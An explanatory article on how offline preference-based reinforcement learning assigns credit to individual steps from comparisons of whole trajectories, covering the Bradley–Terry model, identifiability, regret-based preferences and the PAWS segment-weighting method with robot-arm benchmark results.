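# Credit assignment from trajectory-level preferences in offline reinforcement learning

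## What does a learner have when it is shown only comparisons of whole trajectories?

Offline preference-based reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions, such as the movements of a robot arm. The program learns from records of past behaviour and from judgements about which of two recorded stretches was better. It receives no score for any single decision. Credit assignment here means using these judgements to work out which decisions within the stretches were good.

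Most reinforcement learning relies on a reward formula written by an engineer, and good formulas are hard to write. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt, and so may cover the dirt up. A person who could not write the right formula can often still watch two attempts and say which is better. An expert could also compare two actions in the same situation, but would then have to predict where each one leads. Wirth and colleagues consider whole trajectories the least demanding to compare, because the expert can see the outcomes. The algorithm must then work out which actions made one trajectory better than the other.

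### States, rewards and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At every step the learner is in a state $s$, which describes its situation, and takes an action $a$. The probability of the next state $s'$ depends only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy from the start to the end of a task produces a trajectory, $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_H, a_H)$, and the number of steps $H$ is the horizon.

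Each action in each state has a step reward $r(s,a)$. The return of a trajectory is the sum

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t, a_t).$$

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, as textbooks do. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Papers on preferences generally add up a trajectory's rewards without discounting them. Wirth and colleagues explain that an expert should not have to think about discounting, and that the sum is finite without it because the trajectories are finite.

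A total for a finished trajectory is no direct help to a learner that has to act now, so reinforcement learning works with expected future returns. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$ onwards. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the learner first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, measures how much better that action is than what the policy would get on average. The Bellman equation ties each value to the next one:

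$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^\pi(s')\big], \qquad V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

A value function that satisfies the equation everywhere is Bellman-consistent.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which three cells lie in a column and the only reward, 1, comes from stepping down out of the bottom cell. All the estimates of $Q$ start at zero, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. In the first episode the learner wanders until it steps out at the bottom, so its estimate for going down from the bottom cell becomes 1. In the second episode it steps from the middle cell to the bottom one. That step earns no reward, but its estimate becomes $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ because the bottom cell now has a value of 1. One episode later the top cell's value becomes $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. The estimate for going up from the middle cell eventually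 becomes 0.73, so for a learner that otherwise heads straight down, the advantage of going up from there is about $-0.17$.

This kind of update is called temporal-difference (TD) learning. Each update uses a single transition $(s, a, r, s')$ to shrink the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation. It needs a number for $r$, which a learner with only comparisons does not have.

### What "offline" rules out

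In offline reinforcement learning, as Levine and colleagues define it, the learner trains on a fixed dataset collected once with a behaviour policy that may be unknown. The new policy interacts with the environment only after training. Off-policy methods also learn from data that other policies produced, but classically they keep collecting new data during training. Usage varies, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis, uses "offline" only for the strict case with no further data collection.

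The learner therefore cannot try an action that the records lack, or produce new behaviour and ask a judge about it. An experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) suggests that the second limit matters. In one variant of the method, all the comparisons were gathered at the start of training instead of throughout. The fitted reward captured only part of the true one, and in the video game Pong the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. However, the policy in this experiment could still reach states that none of the comparisons covered, whereas offline algorithms usually keep a policy close to the recorded data. The result is therefore a warning about static labels more than a measurement of the fully offline case.

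An offline preference-based learner usually has two datasets. One is a small set of trajectory pairs, each labeled with a single bit that records which trajectory the judge thought better. The other is a much larger set of trajectories with neither labels nor rewards, from which the pairs are generally drawn. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used 15 comparisons and a million recorded transitions to steer a simulated ball through a small maze. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used 100 or 200 comparisons and one expert demonstration on robot-arm tasks. The learner can use the large set to learn how the world responds to actions, but all its evidence about what the judge wants is in the small set.

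Theorists tend to assume that the judge compares complete trajectories. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) take $N$ independently drawn pairs of $H$-step trajectories and begin with the case in which the learner already knows the transition probabilities. Most experiments instead use short, fixed-length segments. Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of one to two seconds, and the average answer took three to five seconds. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. A segment also leaves the learner to work out which steps explain the preference, but it has fewer steps to consider than a whole trajectory, so success with such short clips is weak evidence about labels on an entire task.

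Segments also tend to begin in different states, and a judge may prefer one only because it started from a better position. Wirth and colleagues wrote that they knew of no algorithm that could handle trajectories with different starting states. Christiano and colleagues used clips that started in different states. They acknowledged that this makes labels harder to interpret, but reported that their method still worked.

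Often the judge is a program that prefers whichever segment has the higher true return, which the learner cannot see. Researchers then don't need people to label the segments, and they can score the final policy against a known reward. Shin and colleagues ran their benchmark comparisons this way and added a pilot study with six people. The drawback is that the program always adds up step rewards and makes no mistakes, while people may judge differently and make errors. Gao and colleagues point to psychological evidence that human judgements often depend on a few decisive moments. On the simulated robots of Christiano and colleagues, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot. Human labels did clearly better there, apparently because people were told to favour a robot that stood upright.

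### The Bradley–Terry model

Turning comparisons into numbers requires an assumption about how returns produce labels. Write $\hat r$ for a reward model, a function (these days a neural network) that assigns an estimated reward to each step, and $\hat R(A)$ for the sum of those estimates over segment $A$. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general, puts the probability that the judge prefers $A$ to $B$ at

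$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}} = \sigma\big(\hat R(A) - \hat R(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

If two trajectories have equal returns, each is equally likely to be preferred. A trajectory whose return is higher by 1 is preferred with probability 0.73, and one whose return is higher by 3 is preferred with probability 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

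Fitting the reward model means choosing $\hat r$ to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. With $y = 1$ when the judge preferred $A$ and $y = 0$ when the judge preferred $B$, the logistic loss (or cross-entropy) over all labelled pairs is

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(A,B,y)} \Big[\, y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y) \log P(B \succ A) \Big].$$

Suppose the model scores $A$ 1 point higher than the other trajectory. The pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the judge prefers $A$ and 1.31 if the judge prefers the other. A tie can be labeled $y = \tfrac12$. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people still make mistakes when one clip is far better than the other, and the formula alone gives such mistakes a probability near zero.

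The formula depends only on the difference between two returns. Zhan and colleagues allow any increasing function in place of $\sigma$, but the labels still give information only about how much better one trajectory is than another, not about the return of one trajectory alone. For segments of equal length, adding the same constant to every step reward changes no probability, so Christiano and colleagues shifted their fitted rewards to a mean of zero before using them. A more serious problem is that quite different step rewards can add up to the same totals.

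*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which carries preferences over from one robot task to another, still starts from the same formula and loss.

### From labelled pairs to a policy

The standard pipeline has two stages, which Shin and colleagues set out as an algorithm. It first cuts snippets out of the recorded trajectories and pairs them up, and a judge labels some of the pairs. To choose which pairs to label, Shin and colleagues train several reward networks from different random starting points and ask the judge about the pair on which the networks disagree most. They score each pair by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of networks that rate the first snippet higher, so an even split scores highest. After each round of answers, they retrain the networks on all the labels so far.

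The fitted reward model then adds an estimated reward to every transition in the large dataset, so that $(s, a, s')$ becomes $(s, a, \hat r, s')$. The second stage runs an ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm on these data. Shin and colleagues mainly used advantage-weighted regression, which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those with a high estimated advantage. Gao and colleagues used implicit Q-learning, which fits its values on recorded actions only. Both algorithms treat $\hat r$ as an observed reward. The second stage does not use the preference labels or check how the reward model divided each trajectory's total reward among its steps.

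The clearest demonstration of the pipeline is in an open maze, where the recorded data contained only trips between random points. One of the researchers compared segments of these trips and preferred those that fitted a counter-clockwise circuit. The final policy orbited the maze counter-clockwise, although no recorded segment contained a full orbit. It had combined pieces of different trips, which is called stitching.

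The parts of this pipeline existed before they were combined. Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a formal framework and tested it in two case studies. Other early work asked experts to judge whole trajectories and described those trajectories with hand-made features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used deep networks and comparisons of short clips to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. They estimated that they had collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier trajectory-based work, with less than ten times the human effort. Wirth and colleagues surveyed the field in the same year and mentioned briefly that a single round of learning can run on stored trajectories and preferences. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), an early version of the work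 by Shin and colleagues, focused on the offline problem. Their 2023 paper claims to formalise this as a new problem but acknowledges that the individual components were not novel.

### The credit assignment problem

A preference label compares the total rewards of two trajectories, but a policy has to choose one action at a time. Suppose a judge prefers a clip in which a robot arm fumbles for most of the time and then pulls a drawer open to a clip of smooth movement that achieves nothing. The pull deserves the credit, but the label covers the fumbling too. The derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the estimated reward is $-(1-P)$ at every step of the preferred clip and $+(1-P)$ at every step of the other, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. One comparison therefore pushes up the estimated reward for the fumbling exactly as hard as for the pull. Any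 finer distinction has to come from other pairs, in which similar steps appear alongside different ones, or from the way the network generalises between steps. Wirth and colleagues described this in 2017 as the temporal credit assignment problem, and noted that many methods of the time avoided it by scoring whole trajectories. The problem has remained open in later methods. In *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) wrote that current approaches did not address it, and that this was why they needed so much data and learned poor reward functions. Gao and colleagues made much the same criticism of offline methods a year later.

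## Can the reward of each step be worked out from comparisons of totals?

How far a learner can tell steps apart by combining comparisons is easiest to see when labels cost nothing. Suppose a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model compares every recorded pair as often as the learner likes. The learner then knows each win probability exactly and can turn it back into a difference in returns:

$$R(A) - R(B) = \log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)}.$$

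A return is a sum of step rewards, so each pair of trajectories gives one linear equation in which the step rewards are the unknowns. A step that occurs equally often in both trajectories cancels out of the equation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. When the equations don't determine the best policy, it isn't identifiable from those pairs, and neither more labels on them nor a better algorithm will help.

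Many different sets of step rewards can satisfy a single equation about totals. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with pairs of five-step segments that have the same totals but very different rewards at individual steps.

### An example with two steps

An example task has two steps, with one state at each step and two actions, L and R. L always earns 0. R earns 3 at step one and −1 at step two.

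| Trajectory | Step one | Step two | True return | Return if R earns 1 at both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LR | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| RL | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| RR | 3 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The best policy is R and then L, which earns 3.

Suppose the data came from two operators, one who always chose L and one who always chose R, so the records contain only LL and RR. The judge prefers RR with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. Let $d_1$ be how much more R earns than L at step one, and $d_2$ the same difference at step two. The labels give the learner one equation, $d_1 + d_2 = 2$, and further labels add no other equation.

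The true values, 3 and −1, satisfy this equation, but so does an even split of 1 and 1. A learner that settles on the even split chooses R twice and earns 2 instead of 3. The values −1 and 3 also satisfy the equation, and they lead the learner to choose LR, which has the lowest return of all. Every solution fits the labels perfectly, but those with $d_1$ above 2 lead to the best policy, those with $d_1$ between 0 and 2 lead to RR, and those with $d_1$ below 0 lead to LR.

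If the learner had observed step rewards, it would not have had this problem. The second operator's records would contain 3 and then −1, and the first operator's would contain two zeros. The learner could then combine R from one with L from the other, a combination neither operator ever used.

Comparing RL with RR would also determine $d_1$ and $d_2$. They differ only at step two, and the return of RL is higher by 1, so the judge prefers RL with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. This gives $d_2 = -1$, and the first equation then gives $d_1 = 3$.

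The two operators' data have good coverage by the usual measure, which is computed one step at a time, even though the trajectory RL is missing. If each operator supplied half of the records, each action appears half the time at each step, so the best policy takes no action more than twice as often as the data do. Zhan and colleagues prove that such failures are possible at any horizon of two or more steps. If the pairs may come from any distribution over trajectories, no algorithm can guarantee a good policy from per-step coverage alone. Their lower bound on the loss does not shrink as the number of comparisons grows.

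### When one policy produced the data

Now suppose a single policy produced the data by tossing a fair coin at each step. Each action still appears half the time at each step, but all four trajectories now occur, and some pairs compare RL with RR. For a chain of $H$ steps with two actions each, the two operators' data still give only one equation for $H$ unknown differences. The coin-tossing policy produces pairs that differ at only one step, and $H$ of these, one for each step, are enough to determine all the differences.

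*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves a general result of this kind. The proof tracks the error in the estimated reward, which is the true step reward minus the estimate. With the even split, the error for R is 2 at step one and −2 at step two. These errors cancel on RR, so they cannot be detected from the two operators' labels. Under the coin-tossing policy, half of the trajectories are RL or LR, where the total error is 2 or −2, so the error can be detected from the labels.

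More generally, suppose the policy's choices depend only on the current state. Then, given that state, what happens next is independent of what happened before. If the reward model's accumulated error varied among trajectories arriving at a state, later errors could not reliably cancel it, and the totals would be wrong too. A reward model that gets the totals right must therefore have nearly the same accumulated error each time a trajectory reaches a given, commonly visited state. Jia and colleagues conclude that per-step coverage is enough for data from one such policy, whether the labels are total scores or preferences, although longer tasks need more data.

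*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) also assumes that one policy produced both trajectories of every pair. Its hard case for learning from total scores is a chain with one state per step and two actions, much like the example above. Learning this chain from total scores is possible, but takes more trajectories than learning it from step rewards.

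These results do not contradict those of Zhan and colleagues, who allow any distribution over trajectories, including that of the two operators with fixed habits. Which result applies depends on how the dataset was collected. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* that real offline data often come from a variety of policies. Recordings pooled from several people can still be enough to identify the best policy if each person varied their choices enough, but they may not be if each person did the task in one fixed way.

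### Harmless ambiguity

Even a complete set of comparisons does not determine the reward of each step. In the example, adding 10 to the reward of both actions at step one and subtracting 10 from both at step two changes no return, so no label changes. R now earns 13 and then −11, but it is still better than L by 3 at step one and worse by 1 at step two, so the best policy is the same.

This is a case of potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues studied in 1999. It replaces the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

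$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ can be any function of the state that is zero at the end of the task. In the example, $\Phi$ is 10 at the second state and 0 elsewhere. Without discounting, the added terms cancel along a trajectory until only $-\Phi(s_1)$ is left. If $\Phi$ is the same at every starting state, all returns shift by the same amount, and comparisons cannot detect this. The best policy stays the same because every action in a state loses the same $\Phi(s)$, and the next step takes back whatever $\Phi(s')$ added.

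Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that when a Bradley–Terry judge compares every possible trajectory from start to finish, this is the only ambiguity apart from the rewards of steps that the learner can never reach. They call an ambiguity tolerable for a purpose if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result for that purpose. Shaping is tolerable when the purpose is to find the best policy, but the choice between (3, −1) and (1, 1) is not. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) takes the same approach to tasks with several objectives, first describing all the rewards that would produce the same comparisons and then working out what they still guarantee.

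An offline learner rarely has every possible trajectory, though. Its dataset may leave out steps that the new policy could easily reach, and a wrong reward for those steps can seriously harm the policy's performance.

Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between segments of every length determine the reward of every possible step exactly. These include comparisons between a single step and an empty segment, which reveal that step's reward directly. Most experiments compare only segments of equal length, which can't detect a constant added to every step's reward. Such a constant is harmless only if all trajectories also have the same length.

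### Ambiguity that changes the best policy

Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change comparisons between segments of equal length, but it can change the best policy. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, where the task ends. Its best policy is to hurry. If 2 is added to every step's reward, the robot gains 1 point per step, so its best policy is to avoid the goal forever. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) found that reward models fitted in the standard way performed catastrophically in small grid worlds for this reason.

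Their remedy is to let the robot stay at the goal after finishing, earning 0 for each further step, and to include these idle steps in the segments. A segment that reaches the goal early then contains fewer walking steps than one that doesn't, so the added constant no longer cancels. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports a similar benefit from adding pairs that reduce this ambiguity. With these pairs, the fitted rewards led to near-optimal behaviour more often on every dataset.

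Rewards are also ambiguous when the judge never makes mistakes. The equations at the start of this section require win probabilities, but a perfectly consistent judge provides only an order. An order is enough to find the best trajectory in the two-step example, because RL beats the other three, but it is not enough when actions have random outcomes. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action that earns 0 and a risky one that wins or loses with equal probability, where a loss is worth -10. The risky action is better on average only if a win is worth more than 10, but a judge who makes no mistakes ranks a win first, the safe outcome second and a loss last whether a win is worth 9 or 11.

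The order of totals can also mislead when nothing is random. Suppose a learner can leave a state directly, for a reward of −3, or by a two-step detour. The detour is better if each step gives −1 and worse if each gives −2. A judge who compares single steps without error prefers a detour step to the direct exit in both cases, so these comparisons can't determine which route is better. Knox and colleagues show how to build such tasks for segments of any fixed length.

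A noisy judge reveals more than an error-free one, because the rate of mistakes shows how far apart two returns are. Measuring that rate can require a huge number of labels. In the gamble, a Bradley–Terry judge would choose the safe outcome over the win about once in 8,100 comparisons if the win is worth 9, and about once in 60,000 if it is worth 11. Skalse and colleagues stress that the method also works only if the mistakes follow the assumed formula. Many experiments use simulated judges that make no mistakes, so their labels contain only the order of the returns.

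### Sharing rewards across states

So far, the reward of each action in each state has been a separate unknown. A real reward model generalises between steps, which adds equations. Suppose R at step two is a wasted movement, and two other trajectories in the data differ only in whether the robot makes that movement. Comparing them shows that the movement lowers the total reward by 1. If the reward model generalises this to step two, we can work out that $d_1 = 3$ without a recording of RL.

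Zhan and colleagues make this precise for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. The data then have to cover the difference in features between the target policy and a reference, but not each trajectory. If R has a separate feature at each step, the two operators' data determine only the sum of the two weights, and finding the best policy requires knowing each weight separately. The same data are enough to determine the weight of a single feature that counts how often R occurs.

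But an added equation may be false. Counting R in this way assumes that it earns the same at both steps. The equation becomes $2d = 2$, whose only solution is $d = 1$, so the learner confidently picks RR. The guarantees from Zhan and colleagues, and from Jia and colleagues, assume that the model can represent the true reward. In this example it can't, and the labels from LL and RR don't show this.

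At the other extreme, no state occurs in two different trajectories after they diverge. Researchers often describe language models this way, with each action adding a token (a word or part of one) and the state being all of the text so far. Jia and colleagues note that per-step coverage then amounts to coverage of whole trajectories. After two texts diverge, what the reward model learns from one applies to the other only if the model generalises between similar passages.

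### Do people judge totals at all?

All of this assumes that the judge adds up rewards. Knox and colleagues argue that people often don't. In one example, they compare two clips. The first ends as a car speeds towards a wall, and in the second a car escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The first has the higher total because it ends before any crash, while the second includes a penalty for the scrape. They suspect that most people would still prefer the second.

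They propose that people judge regret, meaning how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best ones. With $V^*$ and $Q^*$ for the values under an optimal policy,

$$\text{regret}(A) = \sum_{t} \big[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \big], \qquad P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)\big).$$

Each term in the sum is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed. Suppose an agent has to reach a goal and gets a reward of −1 for every step. A segment of two steps towards the goal and a segment of two steps away from it both have a total reward of −2, but the first has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4.

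Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based comparisons of all segments of a given length identify the set of best policies, even if the judge makes no mistakes. The segments that no other segment beats have zero regret and contain exactly the best actions. In the gamble above, this judge ranks the risky action by its average result and ignores whether it won.

To test the idea on people, they collected preferences from online workers about a delivery task on a grid. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the standard model, and rewards learned with it tended to produce better policies. The task had no random outcomes, so the experiment did not test whether people overlook luck. The model also assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is harder to believe when they know little about the task. Cho and colleagues add that true regret should depend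 on the policy that produced the segment, whereas the optimal advantage treats every segment as if an optimal policy would take over after each action.

Comparing regrets instead of returns doesn't help with the data from the two operators. When trajectories start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance, regret is the best possible return minus the actual one. LL has a regret of 3 and RR a regret of 1, so the judge still prefers RR with probability 0.88, and the labels still can't be used to tell which step made the difference.

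If people do judge regret, a learner that fits the standard model to their labels estimates the optimal advantage and treats it as a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) found in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that this mistake does surprisingly little harm. In the two-step example, the advantages are −3 for L and 0 for R at step one, and 0 for L and −1 for R at step two. Used as rewards, they lead to the same best policy as the true rewards. In a task without random outcomes, the optimal advantage is the true reward after shaping with $\Phi = V^*$, so this is another case of ambiguity that doesn't change the best policy.

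Using estimated advantages as rewards can even be useful. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, so a learner need not look ahead to find it. In small grid worlds, Q-learning, a TD method, learned faster from estimated advantages than from the true reward. The same property may explain why chatbots can be trained successfully to maximise the score of each reply and ignore later turns. Ignoring later turns is correct if the score is an optimal advantage, though it would be short-sighted if the score were a reward.

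Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage of any policy, not only an optimal one, can serve as a reward without changing the best policy. Using a $Q$-function as the reward may change the best policy, because it counts future rewards more than once. Suppose one action earns 2 and ends the episode, while another earns 0 and then 1.5. The first action is better. With $Q$ as the reward, the first action still earns 2, but the second path earns 1.5 at both steps, for a higher total of 3.

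Errors in the estimated advantages can affect whether the learner finishes the task. The highest estimate in each state should be exactly 0. If it is above 0 in some state, the learner may find a loop that gains reward each time round, and then it does best never to finish. If every loop loses reward, it finishes even when it should carry on. In 1,080 runs in small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues compared treating the estimates as rewards with taking the action that had the highest estimate. The two approaches performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the better approach was the one predicted from the loops. Including idle steps after the end of the task brought the highest estimates closer to 0, but the learner was still often biased towards or against finishing.

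## Why does a reward model that ranks trajectories well misjudge single steps?

Even when the labels contain enough information to find the best policy, a learner may not extract it. Researchers fit a reward model to a limited number of labels, check that it ranks new pairs of trajectories correctly, and then use its estimates for single steps. Accurate ranking is only weak evidence that those estimates are correct.

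In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), reward models ranked new pairs about as accurately as their training pairs, so they had not simply memorised the labels. But policies trained on the learned rewards performed very badly under the true rewards. In one task, an agent had to reach a target with its arm. The reward model distinguished clips of successful reaching from clips where the agent only folded its arm, and it ranked 96.6% of such varied pairs correctly. Yet it strongly preferred an agent that folded its arm and then spun.

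### What one label does to each step

Take one pair in which the judge preferred $A$ to $B$, and call the difference between the estimated returns the margin, $\Delta = \hat R(A) - \hat R(B)$. This pair adds $\ell = -\log \sigma(\Delta)$ to the logistic loss, and the derivative of $\ell$ with respect to the margin is $-(1-\sigma(\Delta))$. Raising the estimate for any single step of $A$ raises the margin by the same amount, and raising the estimate for a step of $B$ lowers it by the same amount. By the chain rule,

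$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat r(s^A_t, a^A_t)} = -(1-\sigma(\Delta)), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat r(s^B_t, a^B_t)} = +(1-\sigma(\Delta)).$$

The right-hand sides don't depend on $t$, so the label pushes every step of $A$ up and every step of $B$ down equally hard.

The push is 0.88 when the model ranks the pair wrongly by 2 points, 0.5 when it rates the segments equally, 0.12 when it ranks them correctly by 2 points, and 0.02 when it ranks them correctly by 4. It never reaches zero, so if the judge always prefers $A$, the margin keeps growing for as long as training continues. This contradicts Gao and colleagues, who found almost flat reward curves on simulated robot-arm tasks and attribute them to a loss that stops pushing the totals apart once the margin is positive. The push also weakens equally at every step, so the weakening can't explain why the steps end up with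 similar rewards. A better explanation is that the push was equal at every step to begin with. Between two segments of 64 steps, a margin of 2 requires an average difference of only 0.03 per step.

Equal pushes also determine which solution training reaches when several fit the labels. With the two operators' data from the L/R example, gradient descent that starts from zero and adjusts each step reward separately ends at the even split, which produces the wrong policy.

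### How differences between steps arise

The pushes from different pairs add up, and this can separate the steps. Let $n^+$ be the number of times a step occurs in the preferred segment of a pair, $n^-$ the number of times it occurs in the other segment, and $P$ the probability that the model gives to the judge's choice. The total upward push on that step's estimate is

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} (1-P)\,\big(n^+ - n^-\big).$$

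Suppose there are ten pairs of robot clips, and the untrained reward model gives each clip in a pair a 0.5 probability of being preferred. The robot pulls a drawer open once in every preferred clip and never in the others. It makes a fumbling movement once in every preferred clip and once in nine of the others. In the first update, the total gradient is 5 for the pull's reward and 0.5 for the fumble's. The pull gets most of the credit because the fumble is almost as common in the rejected clips as in the preferred ones. But if a more skilful operator recorded the preferred clips and also happened to hold the arm in an unusual posture once in each, that posture would get as much credit as the pull.

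There are usually far more possible steps than comparisons, as *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) points out for a closely related loss, so many different step rewards can fit the labels. Which of these the model learns depends on its initialisation and on how it generalises.

In a neural network, all the steps share the same parameters. If two segments are nearly identical, raising one total and lowering the other require nearly opposite changes, and most of the update cancels. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, measured this in reward models for language models, which give each response one score. The score is a linear function of the network's final internal representation $h$ of the response. In that last layer, the size of the update is exactly

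$$(1-P)\,\lVert h_A - h_B \rVert.$$

Pairs of responses with similar representations therefore get weak updates even when the model ranks them wrongly. Pairs that tested reasoning, such as a correct program and a copy with one logical error, had the weakest updates of any category. Xie and colleagues then gave close pairs more weight and distant pairs less, which improved the reward models, by over 5% on reasoning.

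This is a problem for credit assignment because a pair that differs at only one step is the best evidence about that step. Xie and colleagues did not study step rewards, but the same cancellation should occur between two segments with similar movements. A weak update mainly slows learning, so it does the most harm when training stops early.

### Errors that cancel in a total

Adding up reward estimates over a segment can also hide large errors in single steps. Suppose each step of a good segment is better than each step of a bad one by half a point, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point. Given one step from each segment, the model picks the better step 64% of the time. Over 64 steps, the true difference grows to 32 points, but the errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the error in the estimated difference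 is only about 11 points. The model now picks the better segment 99.8% of the time.

Researchers train the reward model on segment totals but query it on single steps during policy learning. Taranovic and colleagues centre their argument on this mismatch, which they call a distribution shift. However, a network that scores each step separately receives much the same inputs in both stages. The difference is that the labels constrain only the sum of the step rewards, while policy learning relies on the individual rewards.

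Their remedy, PAWS (preference learning with advantage-weighted segments), uses only the sums in both stages.

### How PAWS works

PAWS first fits an advantage function $\hat A(s,a)$ to the labels. It uses the usual logistic loss but, following the regret model of Knox and colleagues, scores each segment by its summed advantages, $\hat A(\tau) = \sum_t \hat A(s_t,a_t)$, instead of its summed rewards. This loss does not ensure that $\hat A$ is a Bellman-consistent advantage function, which *Contrastive Preference Learning* describes as hard to learn this way. PAWS uses $\hat A$ only to score segments.

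The next stage decides how much each recorded segment should count. If $p_D$ is the distribution of segments in the data, PAWS looks for a new distribution $p$ that has the highest average score without moving too far from the data:

$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p}\big[\hat A(\tau)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_D) \le \epsilon.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much $p$ differs from $p_D$. The solution multiplies the probability of each segment by a weight that grows exponentially with its score:

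$$p^*(\tau) \propto p_D(\tau)\, w(\tau), \qquad w(\tau) = \exp\!\big(\hat A(\tau)/\lambda\big).$$

PAWS then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, using these weights. It maximises

$$\sum_{\tau} w(\tau) \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Segment-level weighting gives every action in a segment the same weight, while single-step weighting gives each action its own weight, $\exp(\hat A(s_t,a_t)/\lambda)$, so it depends on how the reward model divided the segment's total reward among the steps.

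The number $\lambda$ controls how selective the weights are. Choosing it by hand is awkward, so PAWS searches for the value that gives a chosen effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For three segments with scores of 2, 1 and 0, a $\lambda$ of 10 makes the weights almost equal, and the effective sample size is 2.98. It falls to 1.96 when $\lambda$ is 1 and to 1.31 when $\lambda$ is 0.5, because the best segment gets most of the weight. Taranovic and colleagues set the effective sample size to 10% of the data for robot-arm tasks and 30% for locomotion.

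### Whole segments against single steps

The main tests used ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, such as opening a door or inserting a peg, and four locomotion tasks. For each task, the researchers trained an expert with soft actor-critic, an online reinforcement learning algorithm, and saved copies during training. They chose four of these copies, ranging from poor to good, and took equal amounts of data from each. The learner had 50 or 500 labelled pairs of segments and no additional unlabelled trajectories. In the robot-arm tests, each segment was 64 steps long.

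The table shows average success rates, in percent, over the ten robot-arm tasks. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network, scores each step separately, whereas a transformer takes the whole segment as input.

| Method | 50 preferences | 500 preferences |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS, MLP | 51 | 78 |
| PAWS, transformer | 52 | 78 |
| Single-step weights, MLP | 40 | 67 |
| Single-step weights, transformer | 44 | 63 |
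| Preference Transformer | 50 | 74 |
| Implicit Q-learning on fitted advantages | 49 | 71 |
| Contrastive preference learning | 43 | 68 |
| Imitation of all segments | 46 | 57 |

With 500 preferences, switching from single-step to whole-segment weights added 11 percentage points for the MLP and 15 for the transformer. With 50 preferences, single-step weights did worse than imitating all the data, good and bad. The main comparison used ten random seeds, and each score is the peak of a smoothed learning curve. Finding that peak requires trials in the simulator, which a strictly offline learner could not run, but every method was scored the same way.

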